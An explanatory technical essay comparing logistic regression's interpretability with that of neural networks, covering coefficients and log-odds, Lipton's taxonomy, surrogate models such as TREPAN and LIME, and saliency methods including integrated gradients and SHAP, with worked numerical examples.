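# Can complex neural networks be made as interpretable as logistic regression? The evidence from surrogate models and saliency methods

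## What makes logistic regression readable, and what is claimed for neural networks

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Logistic regression is the usual example of an interpretable model. Lenders, doctors and social scientists use it to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, by adding up weighted inputs. Neural networks can do the same job through layers of intermediate calculation and often predict better, but people call them black boxes because a person can't follow the route from input to output. The difference matters when someone has to defend or contest a decision. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models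 with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

Defenders of neural networks often argue that the right tool, applied after training, can make a network about as understandable as logistic regression. This claim is easier to judge if we know what a person can read off a logistic regression, which is somewhat less than people often assume.

### Coefficients and log-odds

A logistic regression with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ computes

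$$p = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and the $\beta$s are the coefficients learned in training. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without it, the weighted sum could be 1.3 or −0.2, which are not valid probabilities.

Undoing the sigmoid gives the form in which people interpret the model:

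$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d.$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds (a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1), and its logarithm is the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the model is a weighted sum. One more unit of $x_i$ adds $\beta_i$ to the log-odds, or equivalently multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_i}$, whatever values the other inputs take. Logistic regression is considered readable mostly because this effect is constant, so a reader can tell from one coefficient alone how its input changes the odds in every case.

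The catch is that hardly anyone thinks in log-odds. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example with two people, Alice and Bob. A model predicts some bad outcome and classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that a certain input has a coefficient of about 1.61, which is ln 5, and both want to know what happens if that input goes up by one unit. The odds go up fivefold for each of them, but to get back to a probability they have to convert twice:

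| | Risk before | Odds before | Odds × 5 | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.357 | +0.257 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.625 | +0.375 |

With the same coefficient and the same change, Alice stays low-risk but Bob becomes high-risk. Someone who started at 0.90 would move only to 0.978. The slope of the probability with respect to $x_i$ is $\beta_i\,p(1-p)$, so an input has the most effect on people whose probability is near 0.5 and very little on people near 0 or 1.

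The sign of a coefficient is still easy to use, since a positive one means the risk goes up. The size is harder to use. In a user study by Dervovic and colleagues, even skilled participants could not reliably work out how far a small model's output would move. Networks therefore have a modest standard to meet. Logistic regression gives an exact and global account of each input's effect, but on a scale that has to be converted to answer the question a borrower would ask.

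### What a network's weights mean

Like logistic regression, each unit in the first layer of a neural network takes a weighted sum of the inputs. It adds a constant called the bias and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which returns the number if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the notation $[Wx + b]_+$ for a layer, where $x$ holds the inputs, $W$ the weights, and $b$ the biases, and the subscript means "replace negatives with zero". The next layer takes those results as its inputs, and so on up to a final weighted sum.

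The final step in a classification network is usually a logistic regression. The astronomy paper *Evaluating the feasibility of interpretable machine learning for globular cluster detection* (2022) explains that this regression differs from an ordinary one because it runs on features the network has built. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to an ordinary logistic regression on the original inputs, so everything that makes it hard to read comes from the nonlinear units, which switch on and off.

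A very small network is enough to see the trouble. Give it two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The score is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. Programmers call this function "exclusive or", and no single weighted sum can reproduce it. The effect of $x_1$ on the score depends on the sum of the two inputs. When the sum is below 0, neither unit is on and $x_1$ has no effect. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and raising $x_1$ raises the score by the same amount. Above 1, both units are on, the score simplifies to $2 - x_1 - x_2$, and raising $x_1$ lowers it. Yet $x_1$ enters both units with a weight of +1, and no single weight in the network shows that its effect reverses. To work out the effect, a reader has to combine all the weights and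 also know the value of $x_2$.

The size of a weight is uninformative too. Grillo and Montúfar list two changes that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged. One is to reorder the units in a layer. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the small network above, multiplying the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 would raise those weights from 1 to 10, and changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −0.2 would keep every output the same. In a logistic regression, however, changing any coefficient changes the function.

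The function a neural network computes can determine its weights, so they are not necessarily arbitrary. Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem shows that every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling. They also construct settings where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though no unit is superfluous. Even when we can recover the weights from the function, we may still not be able to say what any of them means.

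The same small network also provides the best mathematical support for the claim that neural networks can be made interpretable. It behaves linearly as long as no unit switches on or off. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) works through an exclusive-or network that also divides the plane into three linear regions. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that any deep ReLU network, however large, is equivalent to a finite set of linear models, each valid on its own patch of the input space. With a sigmoid on the output, each patch has its own logistic regression. Whether that helps a human reader depends on how many patches there are and how much the coefficients change from one to the next, and a finite set can still contain a great many patches with very different coefficients.

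### Lipton's argument that linear models are opaque too

Lipton made the best-known challenge to the contrast, first in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the website KDnuggets, and then more carefully in the 2016 paper. He complained that people called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed that "transparent" covers at least three properties.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, one branch of a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution. Linear models do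 well on this last property and deep networks do badly, though Lipton thought that people who demand interpretability are seldom asking about the training algorithm.

Lipton contrasted all of these with *post-hoc explanation*, which extracts useful information from a finished model without necessarily showing how it works. Examples include a heat map over an X-ray and the statement "this tumour looks like these earlier malignant ones". He pointed out that humans have only this kind of interpretability, since people give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. The advantage of post-hoc explanation is that the model can stay as complicated and accurate as it was. The danger, according to the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can end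 up producing plausible but misleading explanations, much as talk of "leadership" in college admissions has sometimes disguised racial or gender discrimination.

With the terms fixed, Lipton argued that logistic regression loses its advantages under conditions that are common in practice.

A logistic regression is easier to interpret when it has few inputs. With only a handful, a short sentence naming the largest contributions ("high sugar intake and large body mass") may fairly describe a diabetes prediction. In genomics, a model can have a million inputs with the evidence spread thinly over all of them, so a sentence about the top few would misdescribe it. Nobody can work through such a model's calculations by hand either, and a compact neural network might be easier to work through.

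Correlated inputs also make coefficients harder to interpret. In a diabetes model that includes blood glucose, the coefficient for sugar intake may be near zero or even negative, rather than positive as one would expect. Blood glucose is a much better predictor, so training shifts the weight to it. Similarly, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

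Finally, linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks. If an input is the 14th component of a dimensionality reduction, its coefficient is exact, but the input itself has no clear meaning. Deep networks usually work from raw or lightly processed inputs, which are easier to identify.

He concluded that "linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks". This seems right as a statement about the word "interpretable", but it is much weaker support than it appears for the idea that networks can be made as readable as logistic regression. Each of the three objections fails to support that idea in a different way.

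A logistic regression with a million inputs is too large for a person to simulate, but each input's contribution to the log-odds is still exactly $\beta_i x_i$, and working out the effect of changing one input takes a single multiplication. Neural networks of realistic size don't have this property. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves a difference of this kind, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

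The objection from correlation is mostly about whether coefficients reflect causes. A vaccination coefficient that changes sign is a poor guide to what vaccines do, but it still describes how the model uses the vaccination input when the others stay fixed. Anyone studying the causes of flu should be just as cautious with a neural network, because it learns from the same correlated data.

The objection about processed inputs also applies to neural networks. If a classifier's last layer is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers built, the network is a linear model on heavily engineered inputs. No analyst chose those features or wrote down how they were built.

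Lipton himself conceded in the KDnuggets post that deep networks "don't admit simple explanations by introspecting individual model parameters". He showed that some linear models are opaque, which makes those models easier for a network to match on interpretability. That is a good reason not to choose a 50,000-input logistic regression for the sake of transparency, but it doesn't make a network any easier to understand.

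### Three things the claim could mean

People who say that a network can be as interpretable as logistic regression may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that the trained network can itself be read. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and that the explanations researchers find are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to split a network into more interpretable parts as an unsolved question. The relevant evidence comes from interventions, which test whether altering a component changes the output as the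 explanation predicts; from mathematical results on which questions about a network can feasibly be answered; and from tests of simulatability, which measure whether a person who has the model or its explanation can predict the model's output. This is a slightly looser sense of "simulatability" than Lipton's. One such test, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), found no evidence that logistic regression was more simulatable than the neural networks tested, although participants did better with logistic regression on "what if" questions.

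Or they may mean that a *surrogate* can stand in for the network. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few inputs, fitted to the network's outputs. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) explains that the method requires only those outputs, not access to the network's internals. The obvious check is *fidelity*, which is how closely the two models' outputs agree on the same inputs. But a surrogate with high fidelity can still misrepresent how the network reaches its outputs. Suppose a network scores loan applicants by income, and in the available data everyone from one district has a low income. A surrogate that uses only the district could agree with the network on every applicant and still give the wrong reason for its refusals. Barez and colleagues make the general point that models with identical outputs may compute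 them in radically different ways.

The surrogate in that example lacks *faithfulness*, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Faithfulness is hard to measure because this requires some independent knowledge of what the network is doing. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the right answer themselves. Agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's is much easier to measure, but it can't replace faithfulness.

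The remaining possibility is to design a network to be readable from the start. *Creating Powerful and Interpretable Models with Regression Networks* (2021) aims to combine the interpretability of a regression with the predictive power of a dense network. Its method processes each variable, or chosen combination of variables, in a separate part of the network and adds up the results only at the end. *Deep learning generates custom-made logistic regression models* (2020) instead uses a deep network to generate a separate logistic regression for each breast cancer sample.

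Faithfulness is less of a worry with such designs, because the part a person reads also makes the prediction. But the restriction may reduce accuracy compared with an ordinary network on the same data, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still lists networks that are interpretable by default "at low performance cost" as an open problem. The model may also be only partly readable. A doctor can inspect the coefficients that the breast cancer network produces for one patient, but would have to look into the deep network that generated them to learn why they differ from the next patient's.

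## How surrogate models and saliency methods explain a prediction

Surrogate models and feature attributions are common forms of post-hoc explanation (Vidal and Ferry, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over an image or text.

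These scores look like the coefficients of a logistic regression, but whether they can safely be read the same way depends on how the method computed them. The methods differ more than you would expect from their similar-looking output.

### Global surrogates and TREPAN

A global surrogate has to work for every input the network might receive. To build one, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, trains the surrogate to predict the network's outputs rather than the true answers, and then checks the surrogate's fidelity on new inputs.

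Throwing away the true answers may seem odd, but the surrogate is supposed to copy the network, mistakes included. If the network refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, a good surrogate refuses it too. When the outputs are classes, fidelity is the percentage of inputs on which both models give the same class. When they are numbers, a common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x) - \bar f)^2},$$

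where $f$ is the network, $g$ the surrogate and $\bar f$ the network's average output. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1. A surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average has an $R^2$ of 0.

In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. Their earlier paper, *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, had treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network can be queried without limit. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* applied that idea in TREPAN.

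Extra queries to the network make up for the shortage of examples that ordinary tree-growing algorithms face. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of questions, and the algorithm chooses each question using the training examples that reach that point. Because every question divides the examples, the choices near the bottom rest on very few. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients. If the first three questions each halve the data, fewer than 40 patients remain for choosing the fourth. But a network can classify invented patients as well as real ones, so an algorithm that builds a tree to copy the network can always get more examples.

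TREPAN begins by running the training examples through the network and recording the classes. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks the unfinished node (a point where the tree could ask another question) with the most to gain. The score is $\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$, where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and already matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10% but matches on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one.
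2. It makes sure there are enough examples at the node. In the experiments the minimum was 1,000, so if 40 training examples arrived there, TREPAN invented another 960 that would follow the same path and had the network classify them.
3. It looks for the question that best separates the network's classes. Questions can take the form "do at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold?", for example "does the patient have at least two of these three symptoms?". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds more one at a time, either keeping the threshold or raising it by one.
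4. It checks each new branch. If the network almost certainly gives nearly all the inputs there the same class, the branch ends. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), explains how TREPAN generates its examples. TREPAN estimates how each input variable is distributed in the training data and draws a value for each. Craven chose to imitate the real data rather than sample evenly from all the cases that satisfy the questions higher up the tree, because a short tree often can't match the network everywhere and should match it where cases actually occur. Drawing the values separately ignores relationships between variables, so it can produce a 25-year-old with the blood pressure of an 80-year-old. To reduce this problem, TREPAN re-estimates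 the distributions from the examples at a node whenever a statistical test shows that they differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

On four datasets, the finished trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of held-out examples. Craven and Shavlik saw it as an advantage that TREPAN places no requirements on the network's architecture or training, so the algorithm works on almost any classifier. But this also means that the tree contains no information about the hidden units, so high agreement with the network's predictions doesn't make it faithful to how the network computes them.

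### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

A tree with 15 questions may be too crude to explain the prediction for one particular applicant. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) approximated the model only around the case in question, instead of copying the whole model. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, call this a local surrogate, as opposed to a global one. The method, LIME, is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the model's outputs.

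For a text or an image, LIME works like this:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are "superpixels", which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A list of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and run each copy through the model.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on its distance $d$ from the original: $\text{weight} = \exp(-d^2/s^2)$.
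4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, using at most $K$ parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

The number $s$, known as the kernel width, sets how large the neighbourhood is. With $s = 0.5$, a copy at distance 0.1 has a weight of $e^{-0.04} = 0.96$. At distance 0.5 the weight is $e^{-1} = 0.37$, and at distance 1 it is $e^{-4} = 0.02$, so copies that far away hardly affect the result. Written out, the last step chooses the linear model $g$ that minimises

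$$\sum_{z} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{s^2}\right)\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ its list of ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues first select the $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those parts by weighted least squares.

The online textbook chapter *LIME* describes a spam filter for YouTube comments that gave the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. Copies of the comment with words removed still scored 99% if they kept "channel!" and 17% if they didn't. LIME gave "channel!" a large positive coefficient and the other words shown a coefficient of zero, which makes the filter's behaviour on this comment quite easy to understand.

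Explanations like this can expose flaws in a model that its accuracy alone does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing "Posting" belonged to the atheism class.

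LIME's problems start with the choices a user has to make before running it. The user can simply delete a word from a comment, but has to replace a removed image patch with something else. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, explained a photograph that a network had classed as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They covered every patch except the most important one. When they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%, partly because the edges between patches remained visible. When they filled the patches with black, the network's top two answers were Siberian husky and chihuahua.

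The same photograph shows a limit of the linear model in the last step, which adds up a separate contribution from each patch and so can't account for overlap between patches. LIME gave the two most important patches scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch uncovered, the probability was 77%, and uncovering the second raised it only to 81%. The patches were next to each other, and much of what the second showed was redundant once the network had the first.

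For data in tables, the user also has to decide how large a neighbourhood to use around the prediction. The *LIME* chapter points out that the standard Python program draws its altered copies around the centre of the training data rather than around the person whose prediction it is explaining. The kernel width sets the size of the neighbourhood, and its default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 3 for a table with 16 columns. The chapter finds no good justification for the 0.75 and no reliable way to choose a better value.

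The width of the region a surrogate is fitted to can change the sign of an input's estimated effect. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a network on two interlocking half-moons of points and explained one prediction with logistic regressions fitted inside circles of different sizes. The coefficient of the first input was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones, where the surrogates agreed better with the network. But Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that a surrogate for a tiny region is of little use to anyone, even if it is accurate. They suggest showing users a range of sizes. This seems sensible, though a user who sees the sign change still has to decide which explanation to act on.

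### Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME estimates how the output changes by trying many altered inputs. If the network's weights are available, calculus gives the effect of very small changes directly. The gradient of the output with respect to input $i$,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes a little and everything else stays the same. Software can compute this for every input in a single backward pass through the network, using the same machinery that trains it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to make saliency maps for image classifiers, in which a pixel is bright if a small change to it would alter the score of the chosen class a lot.

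In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients, and it is the same for every case. In a network, the gradient is valid only at the point where it was computed. It can also be zero for an input that strongly affects the score. Suppose a score rises from 0 to its maximum as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, yet reducing the input to 0 would bring the score down to 0.

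One remedy is to make big changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, a method now known as occlusion. Another is to keep using gradients but take them at many points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which needs a starting point called the baseline, such as a completely black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

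$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, the program averages the gradient over evenly spaced points along the path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between the two. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the exact value. For the score that goes flat at 1, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the entire score.

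Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The 2017 paper calls this property completeness and gives the example of an insurance premium, where the amount matters and not just the highest-scoring class. Logistic regression has the same property on the log-odds scale, since its contributions $\beta_i x_i$ add up to the log-odds minus the intercept.

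*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties, which would be a strong reason to trust it over other methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions under four different sets of conditions. Such proofs single out a formula, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

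The choice of baseline affects the attributions because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any input that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph get an attribution of zero, even if the photograph shows a black cat and the network recognised it by its fur. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

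### SHAP and absent inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to share a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time, in a random order. Each time, write down how much the expected prediction changes. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, with $M$ inputs,

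$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$ when all the inputs are put in random order.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions at once. The scores and a base value must add up to the prediction. Missing inputs must score zero. If the model changes so that an input has at least as large an effect as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not go down. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first and third conditions.

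The formula needs a prediction for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, one of the paper's shortcuts, samples some of them and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. LIME gives little weight to a copy with almost everything removed, because it's far from the original, while Kernel SHAP gives it as much weight as a copy with almost nothing removed. With four inputs, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to a copy that keeps one or three of them and 0.125 to a copy that keeps two.

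Most networks can't run with inputs missing, so the meaning of $v(S)$ depends on how the absent inputs are filled in. Lundberg and Lee describe several options. The program can average the network's output over the values that the absent inputs tend to have, given the known ones. It can average over values drawn from the data without regard to the known inputs, which assumes that the inputs are independent. Or it can plug in the average value of each absent input, which gives the right answer if the inputs are independent and the model is linear.

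When inputs are correlated, the choice of how to fill in missing values can change which inputs get credit. Suppose the earlier network scores loan applicants by income, and an applicant's district completely determines their income. If the program fills in income with values typical for the known district, then knowing the district is as good as knowing the income, so the two inputs split the credit equally even though the network never uses the district. If the program draws the income without looking at the district, the district correctly gets zero credit. But the program then has to feed the network combinations of district and income that don't exist, and the network may give odd results for them because none were in its training data.

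The uniqueness proof shows that there is one right division of credit for each way of filling in absent inputs, so it doesn't help choose among those ways.

### One network under every method

The differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand. Let it have two inputs, independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let its log-odds be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -1 + 3\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + 3\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

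At most one of the two hidden units is on at a time, so this equals $-1 + 3|x_1 - x_2|$. The output depends only on the gap between the inputs. An example would be a fraud check that compares the income on a loan application ($x_1$) with the income on a tax return ($x_2$), although real incomes would not be independent. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.1), the gap is 0.8, the log-odds are $-1 + 2.4 = 1.4$, and the probability of fraud is 0.80. An applicant at (0.1, 0.9) gets the same result.

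The gradient of the log-odds at (0.9, 0.1) is (+3, −3), because only the first hidden unit is on there and the log-odds are $-1 + 3x_1 - 3x_2$. At (0.1, 0.9) the other unit is on and the gradient is (−3, +3). On the probability scale, each slope is multiplied by $p(1-p) = 0.16$, which gives a magnitude of about 0.48.

**LIME.** For numerical inputs like these, the simplest form of LIME adds random noise to the numbers and fits a linear model to the log-odds. If the noise is small, nearly all the altered copies stay on the same side of the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the network is exactly linear, and LIME also gives (+3, −3). With more noise, some copies cross the line, and there the slopes are reversed. If the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 13% of copies cross, and the coefficients drop to $3 \times (0.87 - 0.13)$, or about 2.2. With a standard deviation of 1 they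 are about 1.3. (This lets the copies stray outside the range from 0 to 1, which the network allows even if the data don't.)

**Integrated gradients** can start from a baseline of (0, 0). The first input is then the larger one all the way to (0.9, 0.1), so the gradient is always (+3, −3). The attributions are $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$, which add up to 2.4, the rise in the log-odds from −1 to 1.4. If the baseline is (0.5, 0.5) instead, the first input rises by 0.4 and the second falls by 0.4, so the attributions are $0.4 \times 3$ and $-0.4 \times (-3)$, or +1.2 each. They still add up to 2.4, but the second input now counts for the fraud prediction as much as the first does, whereas with the (0, 0) baseline it counted slightly against it.

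**SHAP.** With neither input known, the expected gap between two independent uniform numbers is 1/3, so the expected log-odds are $-1 + 3 \times \tfrac13 = 0$. If only $x_1 = 0.9$ is known, the expected gap is $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$ and the expected log-odds are $-1 + 1.23 = 0.23$. Knowing only $x_2 = 0.1$ also gives 0.23. With both known, the log-odds are 1.4. The inputs can be revealed in two orders. $x_1$ adds 0.23 if it comes first and $1.4 - 0.23 = 1.17$ if it comes second. SHAP averages the two to get 0.7, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for $x_2$. At (0.1, 0.9) every number in the calculation is the same, so SHAP again gives (+0.7, +0.7).

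Those values depend on filling in absent inputs with random draws. Using the average value of 0.5 instead gives (+1.2, +1.2), and using zero gives (+2.4, 0).

**A global linear surrogate.** If we fix $x_1$ at $a$ and average over $x_2$, the expected log-odds are $-1 + \tfrac32\bigl(a^2 + (1-a)^2\bigr)$, which is a symmetrical U-shaped curve. The best straight line through this curve is flat, and the same is true for $x_2$. The best linear surrogate therefore has coefficients of (0, 0), predicts log-odds of 0 for everyone, and has an $R^2$ of zero.

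A surrogate can also add up one curve for each input, as an additive model does, instead of using straight lines. The network's log-odds have a variance of $9 \times (\tfrac16 - \tfrac19) = 0.5$. The best curve for each input is the U shape above, with a variance of $9 \times \tfrac{1}{180} = 0.05$. The two curves together have a variance of 0.1, so the best surrogate of this kind explains 20% of the variance in the network's log-odds. It gives the applicant at (0.9, 0.1) log-odds of $0.23 + 0.23 = 0.46$, but it gives the same log-odds to an applicant at (0.9, 0.9), whose two incomes match and for whom the network's log-odds are −1.

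| Method | At (0.9, 0.1) | At (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME with little noise | (+3, −3) | (−3, +3) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (+2.7, −0.3) | (−0.3, +2.7) |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | (+1.2, +1.2) | (+1.2, +1.2) |
| SHAP with independent inputs | (+0.7, +0.7) | (+0.7, +0.7) |
| Best global linear surrogate | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A small decision tree does rather better than the linear surrogate. The tree checks whether $x_1$ is above 0.5, then whether $x_2$ is, and predicts fraud when exactly one of them is. The network's probability of fraud passes 0.5 when the gap exceeds 1/3. That happens for 7/9 of the inputs where the tree predicts fraud and 1/9 of the rest, so the tree matches the network on 5/6 of all inputs, or 83%. However, an algorithm that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing this tree's first split, because the network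 predicts fraud for 4/9 of the inputs on either side of it.

All the entries in the table are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change for the first applicant. If the tax return showed an income of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the log-odds of fraud would fall by 0.3 and the probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.75. SHAP compares the applicant with the population. Having a tax-return income of 0.1, rather than one drawn at random from the population, raised the log-odds by 0.7 on average. The linear surrogate measures the overall trend across all applicants, which is flat.

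These numbers are easy to misread. An applicant who saw +0.7 next to the tax-return income might conclude that a higher income on the tax return would look more suspicious, when it would look less suspicious. A regulator who saw only the global coefficients might think that the network didn't use income at all.

Logistic regression mostly avoids this problem. The gradient of the log-odds, LIME on the same scale and the global linear surrogate would all return the coefficients $\beta_i$. Integrated gradients would return $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP with independent inputs returns $\beta_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average. Anyone who knows the inputs and the averages can convert one explanation into another, at least for inputs that differ from their average. No such conversion exists for the fraud network. SHAP gives (+0.7, +0.7) at both points,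 but the slopes there are opposite, so an applicant can't tell from the SHAP values which way to change the inputs.

The pair (+3, −3) also doesn't show how wide a range of inputs it holds for. Here it holds for half of all inputs, but the numbers would be the same if it held only for a tiny region around one applicant. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation provides no tangible information about a complex model unless we can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

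### Local function approximation

The methods have such different origins that it wasn't obvious how to compare them. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them do the same thing with different settings. Each one finds the simple model $g$ that best matches the black box $f$ on altered versions of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal Z}\;\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

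The set $\mathcal G$ contains the allowed simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. The random alteration $\xi$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal Z$, called the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between either the two models' outputs or their slopes.

The eight methods also include C-LIME, the noise-adding form of LIME used on the fraud network; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of its input.

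| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes parts, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Removes parts, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Treats one part at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
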